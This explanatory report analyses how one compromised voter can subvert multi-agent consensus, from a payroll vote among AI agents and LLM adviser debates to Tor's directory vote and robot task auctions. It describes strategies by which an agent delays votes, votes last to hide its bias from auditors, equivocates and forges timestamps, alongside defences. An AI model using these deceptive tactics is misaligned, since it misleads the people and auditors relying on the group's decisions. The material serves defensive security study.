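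The payroll vote illustrates the first half of the proof. Votes are listed in the order A, B, C, so XXY means that A and B vote X and C votes Y. If XXX must lead to X and YYY to Y, and the starting votes always settled the result, the result would have to switch somewhere in the sequence XXX, XXY, XYY, YYY, where each step changes one vote. Suppose it switches between XXY and XYY, which differ only in B's vote. If B stopped before sending anything, A and C would have the same information in both cases and would have to reach the same decision. So at least one of those two starting points leaves both results possible.

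In the second half, Fischer and colleagues show that the undecided state can continue. Whichever message is due next, the network can deliver it, perhaps after some others, and leave both results possible. Repeating this forever produces a run in which every message arrives and nobody decides. They prove that such a run exists, not that it is likely, and they point out that their result doesn't make the problem unsolvable in practice. They suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring a decision only with probability 1.

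The timing assumptions come from *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988). In one version, a maximum delay exists but the agents don't know what it is. In the other, they know the maximum, but delays are guaranteed to stay within it only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilisation time. Under the paper's protocols, honest agents never disagree, however late the messages are, and they are guaranteed to reach a decision once delays stay within the limit for long enough. These protocols need the larger group size in the earlier table, 3f + 1 members if up to f may lie, even with signatures.

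They also explain why a company can't simply pick a time limit and treat every late agent as faulty. If the limit is too short, all the agents may soon count as faulty, and the agreement requirement doesn't restrict what faulty agents decide.

### Two ways to count at the deadline

Suppose the payroll vote closes at noon. A secure server counts the votes, A votes for Y as soon as voting opens, and B and C each vote for X with probability 0.8. The attacker can also delay C's vote until after noon. As an ordinary insider, A can't do this directly, though it might get the same effect by giving C slow work just before the deadline. Otherwise the attacker needs some control over the network or a machine that relays messages.

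One possible rule gives the job to the worker with a majority of the votes received by noon. A second requires two votes out of all three registered agents, however many arrive. When only C's vote is late, the two rules differ little. If B votes for Y, Y has two votes and wins under both. If B votes for X, the server has one vote for each worker, and the first rule needs a tie-break. If the earliest vote breaks the tie, A can get its choice by voting before B.

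| Delayed votes | Counting rule | X | Y | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| C's | Majority received, earliest vote breaks ties | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C's | Two of three registered | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C's, only when it is for X | Two of three registered | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| B's and C's | Majority received | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B's and C's | Two of three registered | 0 | 0 | 1 |

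If the attacker delays both honest votes, A's single vote is a majority of the votes received, so no tie-break is needed. Under the registered rule, delay alone never makes Y win when it would otherwise have lost. Delaying C's vote without reading it loses the attacker some wins, because C sometimes votes for Y by mistake. An attacker who can read C's vote avoids this by delaying it only when it is for X. Y then wins as often as it would without any delay, and the process stalls whenever X would have won.

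The harm a stall does depends on how the company responds. If the company holds 50 votes a day and a person takes 20 minutes to settle each stalled one, the selective attack causes an average of 32 stalls a day, which take almost 11 hours to settle. Under that pressure, someone may well decide to relax the quorum.

Rerunning the vote from scratch is worse. If the honest agents judge the workers afresh each time, Y has a 36% chance in every attempt and X has none, so the probability that Y has won after three attempts is 1 − 0.64³, about 74%. It is safer to keep the original ballot open and count C's vote whenever it arrives. The attacker can then delay the result, but X still wins 64% of the time. The server must rely on its own records for timing, because a sender can put a false time in its vote. Task auctions among robots have the same problem.

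If the agents count the votes themselves instead of using a server, deciding by a majority of votes received can also lead B and C to choose different workers. They may have received different votes by noon, and the rule doesn't guarantee the quorum overlap that would prevent conflicting choices.

### Voting last

A can also vote late itself. If it reads the votes of B and C before casting its own, it wins no more ballots than by always voting for Y, because its vote matters only when the other two disagree. But voting last lets A hide its preference for Y. When B and C both choose X, which happens 64% of the time, A votes for X as well. When they split, it votes for Y and decides the result. When both wrongly choose Y, it can vote for X and appear more careful than they are.

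Y still wins 36% of the time, but A votes for the right worker in 68% of ballots, compared with 80% for an honest agent. An auditor would need roughly a hundred ballots with known right answers to tell the two rates apart with any confidence, but only a few to notice an agent that always voted for Y.

The attacker can use the same information to decide when to delay C or try to persuade B. If the ballot has more than two workers, A can also wait to see which bad candidate needs only one more vote.

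### Commit, then reveal

A standard cryptographic method stops an agent from waiting to see the other votes before choosing its own. Each agent first commits to a vote without showing it, and the agents show their votes only after all the commitments are in. The method relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short digest. Nobody can feasibly recover an unpredictable text from its digest or find two texts with the same digest.

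1. **Choose.** Each agent picks its vote and a long random number.
2. **Commit.** It computes the digest of its vote, the random number, its own name and the ballot number, and sends the signed digest to the others.
3. **Close.** The agents compare the digests they have received, so that A can't commit to one vote with B and another with C. After this, the server accepts no new digests.
4. **Reveal.** Each agent sends its vote and random number.
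5. **Check and count.** The others recompute the digest. If it matches, they count the vote.

Without the random number, B could hash "X" and "Y" and see which result matched A's digest. Including the agent's name stops A from copying B's digest and later B's reveal, which would let A match B's vote without knowing it in advance.

The weakness is in step 4, where A can wait until B and C have revealed their votes and then refuse to reveal its own. If the company reruns the ballot whenever a reveal is missing, A can force a new ballot each time B and C both choose X, which happens 64% of the time. If the two honest agents again judge afresh on each ballot, Y wins within three ballots with the same 74% probability as before.

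The company can remove that incentive by treating a missing reveal as a forfeited vote, while still requiring two votes from the three registered agents. Then if B and C have both chosen X, X wins whatever A does. But the rule also penalises an honest C whose reveal is late, because the others can't tell whether a missing reveal is late or deliberately withheld.

Alternatively, at step 2 each agent can split the information that opens its vote into three pieces, one for each agent, so that any two pieces are enough. If A refuses to reveal, B and C can open A's vote together, provided they checked at the start that the pieces A gave them were valid. If the attacker has also cut C off, B cannot open the vote with its piece alone.

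Commit-then-reveal doesn't stop A from persuading B in the discussion before the vote.

### Random timing against jamming

When robots or other agents communicate by radio, an attacker can also jam the channel. *Randomized Transmission Protocols for Protection against Jamming Attacks in Multi-Agent Consensus* (Cetinkaya, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that repeatedly adjust a number, such as a position, towards those of their neighbours. In the earlier protocols it builds on, an attacker who knew the system could work out when each agent would transmit. By jamming for an instant at each of those times, the attacker could block every transmission with very little energy.

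They make each agent transmit at random times that the attacker can't know in advance. With suitable settings, the agents then reach approximate agreement in finite time with probability 1, provided that the attacker jams less than 100% of the time on average. This holds even if the attacker notices each attempt and saves energy by switching off just after blocking it. But the wait has no upper limit, since any finite run of attempts may fail.

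The result applies to averaging, but a vote with a deadline is harder to protect. Suppose the attacker jams on a fixed schedule covering half of the voting period, and C tries to send its vote at five independent random moments. All five attempts fail with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%. If the jamming covers 90% of the period, the probability is 59%.

The attacker may also save its jamming for the vote. In the model, total jamming over a period of length t is at most κ + ρt, where ρ is the long-run fraction of time jammed and κ allows for bursts. The longest unbroken burst is therefore κ/(1 − ρ). With κ at one minute and ρ at one half, the attacker can jam for two minutes, long enough to cover a two-minute voting period. Random timing doesn't help against an attacker who controls a relay and can discard C's messages whenever they arrive.

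### Who speaks first

The order of speakers in a discussion before the vote may change what the honest agents think. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, using agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A leader had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from one or more advisers. A misleading adviser argued for a wrong friction factor, which gave 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32, while a supportive adviser tried to solve the problem properly. The leader's instructions included a warning about misleading advice.

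| Advisers, in speaking order | Runs in which the leader accepted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Misleading | 43.3% |
| Supportive, misleading | 0% |
| Misleading, supportive | 30% |
| Supportive, misleading, misleading | 0% |
| Misleading, supportive, misleading | 26.7% |
| Misleading, misleading, supportive | 10% |

With one adviser of each kind, the misleading adviser succeeded 0% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The last row fits this pattern less well, because two misleading advisers succeeded less often when they both spoke before the supportive one than when the supportive one spoke between them. Two misleading advisers with no supportive one also did worse than a single misleading adviser. Wiesmeier and colleagues suspect that the pair backed each other up too obviously.

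These agents didn't vote, because the leader decided alone. Leaders built on the stronger GPT-4o and o3-mini never accepted the wrong answer from a single misleading adviser. But the speaking-order tests used only GPT-4o mini, so the effect of speaking order may be much smaller in current models.

*When Order Matters*, by Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), is closer to the payroll vote, though it has no attacker. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds, always speaking in the same order, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the group's answer. The experiment covered ten pairs of models and 798 questions from four test sets. The researchers measured influence on the questions where the weaker and stronger models had disagreed when answering alone and the debate settled on one of their two answers. The stronger model's answer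 won in 79.84% of these when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 68.78% to 66.43%.

When the stronger model spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 percentage points and accuracy by 1.64 points. This suggests that speaking late does harm partly because the late speaker agrees too easily. In such a debate, only the first speaker's opening answer is independent of the others, so the three final votes amount to fewer than three independent judgements.

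Later views had more influence, however, in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that the same paper cites. Agents wrote their views independently, and the experiment varied the order in which these appeared in the text given to each agent. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a test of all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democrat agent. Order significantly affected the attitudes they expressed on abortion, climate change and gun violence, mostly in the opening statements and early rounds. By the closing remarks, it tended to make no difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. A longer discussion might therefore weaken an early speaker's advantage, but it also gives a compromised agent more turns.

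On this evidence, A would probably do best to speak first and vote last. Wiesmeier and colleagues recommend letting a trusted agent speak first. The company doesn't know which of its three agents to trust, but it can draw the speaking order at random. In the pipe experiment with one adviser of each kind, tossing a coin to decide who spoke first would have given an average of 15% wrong answers, half the rate when the misleading adviser spoke first.

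## The Tor directory vote: how one authority can produce a second valid result

Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom on the internet. It is not an AI system, but its servers hold an hourly vote that many people's safety depends on. Researchers have worked out in detail how one compromised voter could produce a false result, and have shown how an outsider could stop the vote just by slowing the voters down.

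Volunteers run the more than 8,000 relays that carry Tor's traffic. The user's Tor program, called the client, picks three relays and sends traffic through them in a chain. The first relay can see who the user is and the third can see the destination, but neither sees both. If one party runs all three, the user is no longer anonymous, so the client needs a list of relays that an attacker hasn't tampered with.

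Nine servers called directory authorities maintain that list. A client could ask each of them for its own list and combine the answers, but that would take almost 20 MB per update, and Tor has about two million users a day. Instead, the authorities vote and produce one consensus document. A client accepts it if a majority of the authorities (at least five) have signed it.

### Four rounds every hour

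Tor's specification doesn't fully describe how the authorities behave as a group, so Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*, reconstructed the vote from the source code. It starts ten minutes before the document is due and has four rounds of 150 seconds each:

1. **Vote.** Each authority sends all the others a signed list of the relays it knows about, with their properties.
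2. **Fetch missing votes.** An authority that hasn't received somebody's vote asks the others for a copy.
3. **Compute.** Each authority that has at least five votes combines them by fixed rules. A relay goes into the document if at least five authorities list it. The authority signs its document and sends the signature to the others.
4. **Fetch missing signatures.** Authorities ask for any signatures they lack. An authority that has five matching signatures publishes the document.

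The weak point is round 2, because an authority asks only for votes it doesn't have. Once it has a vote from authority A, it never asks what A sent to the others. The original design, described in the Tor Project's *101 dir voting*, assumed that all authorities would compute the same document if they could all reach one another, so they needed to exchange only their signatures on it. That assumption holds if every authority is honest, but fails if one sends different votes to different authorities.

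### One authority, two votes

Suppose A is compromised and the other eight authorities are honest. The attacker sets up malicious relays and announces them to only four of the honest authorities. Those four list the relays in their votes and the other four don't, so A's vote decides whether the consensus includes them.

A sends four honest authorities a vote that lists the relays, and sends the other four a vote that omits them. The first group counts five votes for the relays and includes them, while the second counts four and leaves them out. All eight apply the rules correctly and sign the result they computed. Even an authority with no record of the relays will sign a document that includes them, because the rules require it to follow the majority.

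A then signs both documents but sends out only its signature on the harmless one. That document now has five signatures, so the second group publishes it. The first group has only four signatures on its document and can't publish it. But A has also received those four signatures, and privately adds its own to make five.

| Authorities | Compromised | Honest signers of the hidden document | Honest signers of the public document | Total signatures, hidden | Total signatures, public |
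|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 3, honest authorities split evenly | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3, as in the demonstration | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 (not valid) |

The first row is possible because two groups of five chosen from nine may share just one member, here A. If clients required six signatures, any two groups of signers would share at least three authorities, so one or two compromised authorities could no longer produce two valid documents in the same hour. However, the vote would then fail with four authorities out of action, rather than the current five.

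The even split among the honest authorities may not last long. According to the Tor Project's *Exchanging votes*, authorities check the votes they receive for relays they didn't know about, and can list those relays in the next vote. The attacker might therefore be able to use a given set of relays in only one vote.

If A only wants to stop the vote, it doesn't need a split. It can, for example, send every honest authority a different bandwidth figure for some relay. Each authority then computes and signs a different document, and no document gets five signatures. According to the Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes*, the document includes a digest of each vote used to compute it, so any difference between two versions of A's vote produces different documents.

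### Getting the hidden document to a client

When a Tor client starts for the first time, it picks a server at random from a built-in list and asks it for the current document. If it picks A, A can send the hidden document. Otherwise, an attacker who controls part of the network between the client and the server can substitute the hidden document, because the client downloads over unencrypted HTTP. The client checks the signatures, finds five valid ones and starts choosing relays from the document. It has no other document to compare it with, and it discards the old document when it downloads a new one, which removes the evidence.

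The attacker must also get the client to choose the malicious relays. Clients choose relays in proportion to their bandwidth, and the authorities cap the bandwidth listed for any relay that fewer than three of them have measured. A single compromised authority can add relays to the list but can't make them look very fast. Three compromised authorities can, by reporting a huge bandwidth for a new relay before any honest authority has measured it.

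Luo and colleagues demonstrated this stronger version on a simulated network of nine authorities running Tor's own code. Three compromised authorities sent votes with false bandwidths to two honest authorities and normal votes to the other four. The two deceived authorities signed the false document, and each logged a warning that it had only two of the five signatures it needed. The three compromised authorities could privately add their own signatures to reach five. The experiment confirms that honest authorities running the real software will sign the false document, but it didn't test the claim that one compromised authority is enough. That claim comes from the count above.

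### Has anyone already done it?

Nobody can rule out that an attacker has already used this method. Tor's archive of published documents wouldn't contain a hidden one. At the time, the tool that monitored the vote collected only the published document and one copy of each authority's vote, so A could send it the harmless version of its vote.

The attack leaves some traces. In the one-authority version, four signatures are missing from the public document, and four authorities have a warning in their logs. But an ordinary delay can look much the same. *Idea to make consensus voting more resistant*, a ticket by Sebastian in Tor's old issue tracker, describes how this happens with three authorities. The third authority is slow, so its vote reaches the second a minute after the others have asked for missing votes and never reaches the first. The first authority then computes a document from two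 votes, while the other two use three.

Tor has reduced this problem since version 0.4.4.1-alpha by having authorities refuse votes uploaded to them after the fetching round begins. The *Outline* chapter of Tor's specification acknowledges that the documents can still differ if only some authorities manage to download a vote. An investigator who finds missing signatures in the archive therefore can't tell whether an attack or a slow connection caused them.

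### A monitor that compares votes

Luo and colleagues reported the weakness to Tor in April 2022 and built TorEq, an addition to Tor's existing monitor. Every authority makes the votes it has received available for download, so TorEq can collect all the copies, up to nine of each vote, and check that they match. If A has sent different votes to different authorities, the honest ones will provide different copies, each signed by A. A contributor to a ticket in the Tor Project's old issue tracker had already suggested collecting the votes seen by each authority to catch this attack.

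The check uses little enough bandwidth and time to run every hour. In tests against the live authorities, the monitor downloaded about 141 MB with the check and 18 MB without it, and took just under four minutes instead of just over two. Tor merged the check in August 2023, under the title *Added watch for validity of votes*.

But the monitor only raises an alarm, and a person must decide how to respond. It doesn't stop honest authorities from signing two documents. An attacker could also flood the monitor with traffic or compromise it along with A. Luo and colleagues advise clients to keep using the last document known to be safe if the monitor finds equivocation, but a new client may have no way to get that document.

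An earlier proposal would have required the authorities to submit every document to a public log so that anyone could trace it. Luo and colleagues found this draft unfinished, with 26 places marked as still to be written or decided. They also warn that the log could become another central point of failure.

### DirCast

To prevent the attack, Luo and colleagues designed a replacement protocol, DirCast, which makes sure that all honest authorities use the same set of votes. Each authority's vote goes through the following steps, with all nine votes running in parallel:

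1. The sender signs its vote and sends it to every authority.
2. Each authority countersigns the vote it received and sends it to all the others. It provisionally accepts a vote that at least five authorities have countersigned, provided it has seen no conflicting vote with the same sender's signature.
3. An authority that accepts the vote announces this, with the five countersignatures as proof. An authority that receives five such announcements passes them on and is finished with that vote.
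4. Meanwhile, the authorities forward any vote that has five countersignatures, adding another signature in each round, for up to five rounds. At the end, an authority that hasn't already finished accepts the vote if it has seen exactly one version and otherwise records a blank.

Forwarding each vote once is not enough if A has accomplices among the authorities, because they can show a conflicting vote to only some honest authorities just before time runs out. In DirCast, a vote that first reaches an authority in the fifth forwarding round must carry five signatures from the forwarding stage. The protocol assumes that at most four authorities are compromised, so at least one of the five signers is honest and has already sent the vote to everyone.

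After this, every honest authority has the same votes and computes the same document as before. Clients need no update. If no authority equivocates, the process takes five rounds instead of four, or 12.5 minutes at Tor's current round length. With equivocation, Luo and colleagues report nine rounds and 22.5 minutes, although their formula gives eight. Both durations are well within the hour.

The DirCast prototype added about 1,000 lines to the 13,000 in Tor's directory-authority module. To limit the extra traffic, authorities send only the changes since the last document, which typically affect less than 15% of the relays. Luo and colleagues tested it with up to 3,000 relays on nine cloud servers in Europe and the United States, and extrapolated that it could produce up to 500 documents an hour with 10,000 relays. In later simulations by a group that included some of the same researchers,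 with 10 Mbit/s of bandwidth per authority, DirCast failed with more than one or two thousand relays, far fewer than Tor has. The existing protocol coped with about 8,000 under the same conditions.

### What Tor has adopted

Tor has adopted the monitor but, as far as its public plans show, has not adopted DirCast. The source code of Tor 0.4.9.2-alpha-dev still lists the old sequence of sending votes, fetching missing ones, computing the document and collecting signatures.

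Tor's developers are rewriting Tor in Rust, under the name Arti. They plan to port the existing voting protocol and expect the new version to produce the same results as the old one (Tor Project, *Arti supports directory authorities*). The plan also includes unspecified "security improvements", which may or may not include a fix. *Arti 2.6.0 released* (gabi, 2026) reports that the work was still under way on 1 September 2026.

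The same plan, which has no date, counts eight directory authorities instead of nine. If that is the current number, one compromised authority can't produce two valid documents in the same hour, because a majority is still five and any two groups of five must share at least two members. It could still gather five signatures for a hidden document, as the last row of the table shows, but the public would then have no new document that hour, which somebody would probably notice. Two compromised authorities could produce both a hidden document and a public one.

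### Five minutes of flooding

DirCast assumes, like the existing protocol, that messages between honest authorities arrive within 150 seconds. Luo and colleagues considered this acceptable for a vote held once an hour. *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then showed how an attacker could break this assumption with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a server with traffic until it has little capacity left for anything else. The attacker doesn't need to control any of the authorities, only to know their internet addresses, which are public.

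The attack targets five of the nine authorities during the first two rounds, when they exchange votes. The other four can communicate normally, but they need five votes to continue. After 300 seconds, the attacker can stop until the next vote.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a network simulator. They didn't flood any servers but limited the bandwidth of five simulated authorities. With 8,000 relays, each authority needed about 10 Mbit/s to exchange its votes in time, and earlier research had estimated that a flooded server has only 0.5 Mbit/s left. If each authority has a 250 Mbit/s connection, the attacker must use up 240 Mbit/s of it. At an estimated $0.00074 per Mbit/s per hour for hired attack traffic, the cost is:

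5 authorities × 240 Mbit/s × 1/12 hour × $0.00074 = $0.074 per vote

Attacking one vote an hour for 30 days would cost $53.28. This is a rough estimate, since Tor doesn't publish the authorities' connection speeds and the effect of their existing defences is unknown. It also leaves out the second vote the authorities attempt 30 minutes after a failed one. Blocking that attempt too would roughly double the cost, which would still be very low.

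Real traffic has already disrupted the authorities. In January 2020, Dingledine told the authorities' operators that thousands of computers were repeatedly downloading the uncompressed consensus document (*Directory authorities DDoSed by consensus fetches*). Two authorities were each handling a sustained 400 Mbit/s and still couldn't communicate reliably with the rest. If all the connections were that fast, the monthly cost estimated above would rise to about $87.

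It is less certain how soon users would be affected. Luo, Zhang and colleagues write that clients stop using a document after three hours, so a few failed votes in a row would make the whole network unavailable. The Tor Project's *Vote and consensus status document formats* states that, in practice, clients keep using an expired document for up to another 24 hours if they can't download a newer one. If so, an attacker would have to block every vote for about a day before existing clients lost access. That would still cost only a few dollars by the same estimate, but the delay would give Tor's operators time to respond.

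### A vote that survives delays

Luo, Zhang and colleagues use a protocol designed for partial synchrony, the timing model of Dwork and colleagues. Making the rounds longer wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker could make the flood longer too. Repeating the vote until it works wouldn't solve it either, because some authorities might finish in one attempt and others in the next, with different documents.

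Each authority sends out its vote and a short signed digest of it. It then reports to a temporary leader which digests it has received. The leader compiles a list and must prove every entry. To include a vote, it needs matching reports from enough authorities to guarantee that an honest one has the full text. To leave one out, it must show either that the sender signed two different digests or that at least one honest authority hadn't received the vote. The authorities then agree on this list using an established protocol such as PBFT, replacing the leader if it stalls. They fetch any missing votes and compute the document only after they have agreed on the list.

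The agreement stage therefore handles only short digests, while the large files can be transferred without a fixed time limit. In a simulation that took five authorities offline for five minutes, the new protocol produced a document about 10 seconds after the attack ended. The existing protocol and DirCast took 35 minutes because they had to wait for the next attempt. Even with 0.5 Mbit/s per authority, the new protocol finished in about 15 minutes.

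It tolerates only two compromised authorities out of nine, compared with four for DirCast. When messages are late, it may also proceed with seven of the nine votes, so an attacker who slows two honest authorities can keep their votes out of the result. Tor would have to weigh attacks by compromised authorities, which are rare, against attacks from outside, which are cheap.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues told Tor about the attack in December 2024 and had received no direct reply when they published. They noted that Tor had promised to deal with its remaining denial-of-service weaknesses through Arti, which then had no code or plans for directory authorities. The plan for Arti now includes unspecified denial-of-service protection for these authorities.

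### Comparing votes among AI agents

If a payroll server accepts any assignment signed by two of three AI agents, A, B and C, then A can make two conflicting assignments valid by signing B's for worker X and C's for worker Y. A Tor client is vulnerable in the same way. Tor's authorities signed all their votes, but none of them checked whether the others had received the same votes.

Every voter must be able to make that check. B and C can do so by forwarding the signed votes they have received to each other before they sign a result. Tor's designers had to consider bandwidth because each vote is about 2 MB, but a vote for X or Y is tiny, so the agents can exchange every vote using almost no bandwidth.

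The company could avoid the wait by letting B sign straight away and having a monitor compare the votes later, but that would be too late to protect payroll records. An attacker could copy them in less than the four minutes that Tor's monitor needs.

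## Robot teams: false bids and false reports in task allocation

Robots that share out tasks can judge themselves, unlike the agents in the payroll vote, which judged other workers. Each robot bids for the jobs it could do, and the highest bidder gets the job. A compromised robot can therefore win a job by raising its bid, without having to persuade anyone.

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced an auction of this kind, with no auctioneer, for fleets of autonomous vehicles. In one version, the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA), a robot can take several tasks. Engineers still use this family of auctions. A recent benchmark, *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), includes the single-task version and an asynchronous form of CBBA, in which the robots don't have to bid at the same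 time.

### How the robots agree on a winner

The auction repeats four steps:

1. Each robot builds an ordered bundle of tasks. It keeps adding the task that would contribute most after those already in the bundle, and it bids that contribution, provided this beats the highest bid it knows of.
2. It sends the robots in radio range its list of winners and winning bids, including what it has learned from others, with timestamps that show how recent the information is.
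3. Each robot compares the lists it receives with its own. A higher bid replaces a lower one, and newer information about a robot replaces older information about the same robot.
4. A robot that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added later, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the lost task first. It then bids again.

The robots need timestamps because they relay information from one another, which can arrive late and out of order. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) adapted the asynchronous version for real-time use.

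Choi and colleagues prove that the robots reach a conflict-free assignment, in which no task has two winners, under reasonable assumptions about the scores. The main one is that a task never becomes more valuable to a robot because of other tasks already in its bundle. The total value is also guaranteed to be at least half of the best possible, but only if the bids are true.

### Three robots and two sites

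Suppose robots A, B and C have to inspect two sites, North and South. Each robot scores a site by how quickly and how well it could do the inspection. Whichever site a robot would visit second gets a lower score because the robot would get there later.

| Robot | North first | South first | North after South | South after North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 35 | 45 |
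| C | 50 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

If all three are honest, A bids 40 for North and then 15 for South. B bids 80 for North and 45 for South, and C bids 70 for South and 30 for North. After they exchange lists, B wins North, C wins South and A gets nothing. A could then bid 30 for South as its first task, but C's bid of 70 is higher. The assignment is worth 80 + 70 = 150, the highest total possible.

Now suppose A is compromised and bids falsely to win North. The shared list shows B's bid of 80, so A bids 81. B loses North and bids again, this time with South as its first task. That raises B's bid for South from 45 to 75, which beats C's 70. C then tries North, but its 50 doesn't beat 81, so A's false bid for one site has changed the winner of both and left C with nothing to do.

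The new assignment is worth 40 + 75 = 115 if A does the inspection, and 75 if it doesn't. But the winning bids on the robots' lists add up to 156, more than in the honest auction, and all the robots agree on who won. Choi and colleagues designed the auction to cope with vehicles that have inconsistent information about their surroundings, so it has to accept scores that other robots would dispute, and A's bid of 81 could be an honest sensor error.

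The commit-then-reveal method, which hides the bids until all are in, would stop A from seeing the number to beat, but A could still bid 100.

A false bid can still do harm after it is withdrawn. If A later withdraws its bid, North is open again, but B already has South and values North at only 35. C wins North with a bid of 50. The team ends up with 75 + 50 = 125, because nothing prompts B to give up South and start again.

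### A false winner with a false timestamp

A can also cause a task to go undone without bidding for it. Suppose B and C are out of each other's radio range, so A relays their lists. The robots have reached the honest assignment, and C's latest information from B is from second 4.

At second 10, A tells C that B has won South with a bid of 75, and timestamps the message second 60. C gives up a task because of a second-hand report only if the report contains a higher bid and is newer than C's latest information from the supposed winner. A's message meets both conditions, so C drops South, finds that it can't beat B's bid of 80 for North, and stops. Meanwhile, A keeps telling B that C has South. B inspects North, and no robot inspects South.

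| What A does | Who does North | Who does South | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids honestly | B | C | 150 |
| Bids 81 for North and does the work | A | B | 115 |
| Bids 81 for North and doesn't go | nobody | B | 75 |
| Bids 81, then withdraws | C | B | 125 |
| Tells C that B has won South | B | nobody | 80 |

If the report had carried its true timestamp of second 4, C would have ignored it as no newer than what it had. Because of the false timestamp, C would also reject B's real list as out of date if a fourth robot passed it on, stamped second 12. Only direct contact with B would correct the error quickly, since B's own message would show that it wasn't claiming South.

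If the clocks agree closely enough, C could refuse any timestamp later than the time on its own clock. A could then stamp its lie as second 10 at most, and the real list from second 12 would correct it. Signatures help more, because A couldn't invent a bid from B if B had to sign each bid together with the task and the time. A could still sign its own bid of 81, though.

### Checking the team as well as each robot

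In the false-report attack, B and C both behave correctly. An engineer who tested them separately would find that B inspected the site it had won and that C gave up a task after receiving a higher bid. The failure shows up only when someone compares their lists, because each robot's list names the other as the winner of South.

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, call what the team has lost "coordination integrity". The term covers whether agents hold consistent beliefs, exchange credible information, and keep their commitments when they assign tasks, avoid collisions or time a mission. They argue that groups such as drone swarms need team-level assurance because testing each agent for robustness isn't enough.

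An intelligent adversary can disrupt a decentralised team by choosing errors that add up. Such teams are supposed to tolerate noise, lost messages and broken members because random errors tend to average out. The adversary can keep each error small enough to look plausible to the agent that receives it, and time it for when the team is replanning or handing over a task. Agents that learn from experience may make this worse, because they train on the distorted results.

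The paper is a position paper with no experiments, and it gives no way to measure coordination integrity. For an auction, one simple check is that, for every task, exactly one robot believes it is the winner and all the others name that robot. In the false-report attack, South fails this check, but the inflated bid passes because all three lists name A. Catching the inflated bid requires comparing A's bids with what A delivers, which tests a single robot, so a team needs both kinds of check.

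### Tests of attacks on the auction

Wang, Hudack and Mou (2021) simulated a cruder version of the false bid in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*. A malicious robot joined the team in the third round of the auction, placed huge bids on every task and left in the eighth round. Under CBBA, the team's total reward fell to zero and stayed there after the attacker left, because honest robots bid only when they can beat the highest bid on record, and the attacker's bids were still on record.

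The proposed replacement is the Iterated Auction-Consensus Algorithm (IACA). In every round, each robot bids its current score for every task, regardless of previous prices. The robots find the highest bid for each task, and each robot adds at most one task to its bundle before the next round. An attacker's old bids therefore disappear as soon as it stops sending them. In the simulation, the reward stopped growing while the attacker was present and resumed growing as soon as the attacker left.

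Replacing CBBA with IACA sacrifices little performance in normal use. In simulations with 20 robots, IACA's total reward was within about 0.2% of CBBA's. IACA needed less computation, but when there were many tasks and large bundles, it needed slightly more communication. It also has no timestamps to falsify, although a compromised relay could still misreport the highest bid within a round. However, IACA requires the robots to move through the rounds together, which the asynchronous versions were meant to avoid.

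IACA doesn't stop an attacker that stays in the team. Wang and colleagues argue that such an attacker exposes itself by constantly broadcasting false information. That is plausible if it places huge bids on every task, but a robot that bids 81 for one site looks like any other bidder.

Mirzaei and Esposito (2014), in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, looked for failures with a program that searches every possible run of a small system. They found that the auction can fail without an attacker if a robot can value a second task more than it would value that task alone. The search took almost two hours with only three bidders and two items.

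Suppose one robot bids 10 for North and, assuming that it gets North, 30 for South. Another bids 10 for South and, assuming that it gets South, 20 for North. Each loses its first task to the other's second bid, so each must drop both tasks. They then bid the same numbers again, and this can continue forever. The convergence proof assumes that robots don't bid this way, but a compromised robot can bid any amount.

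They also tested letting robots bid again on items they had already lost, which the rules forbid. In some runs, the group never reached a conflict-free assignment. One malicious bidder could therefore block the whole auction by repeatedly rebidding. As a partial defence, they suggested that robots sign their messages and record their neighbours' bids, so that each robot can ignore forbidden bids. They left designing and testing such defences to later work.

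In the 2026 benchmark's single-task auction, a message that releases a task clears only the claim it matches and can't erase a stronger competing claim. This makes it hard for one robot to cancel another's genuine bid with a false release, but it also means that honest robots can't easily remove a false high bid. None of these studies measures the effects of false timestamps.

### Joint tasks that need only enough participants

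Some tasks need several robots at once. If three robots must lift a beam together, it doesn't matter whether a fourth and a fifth agree to help, but it matters a great deal if only two turn up. Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *IBGP*, call this the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem, which they introduced in 2024. It replaces agreement among all honest agents with two weaker conditions. Let k be the number of honest agents the task needs:

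- Agreement: of the honest agents that offered to take part, either at least k act or none does.
- Consistency: if every honest agent offers to take part, at least k of them act.

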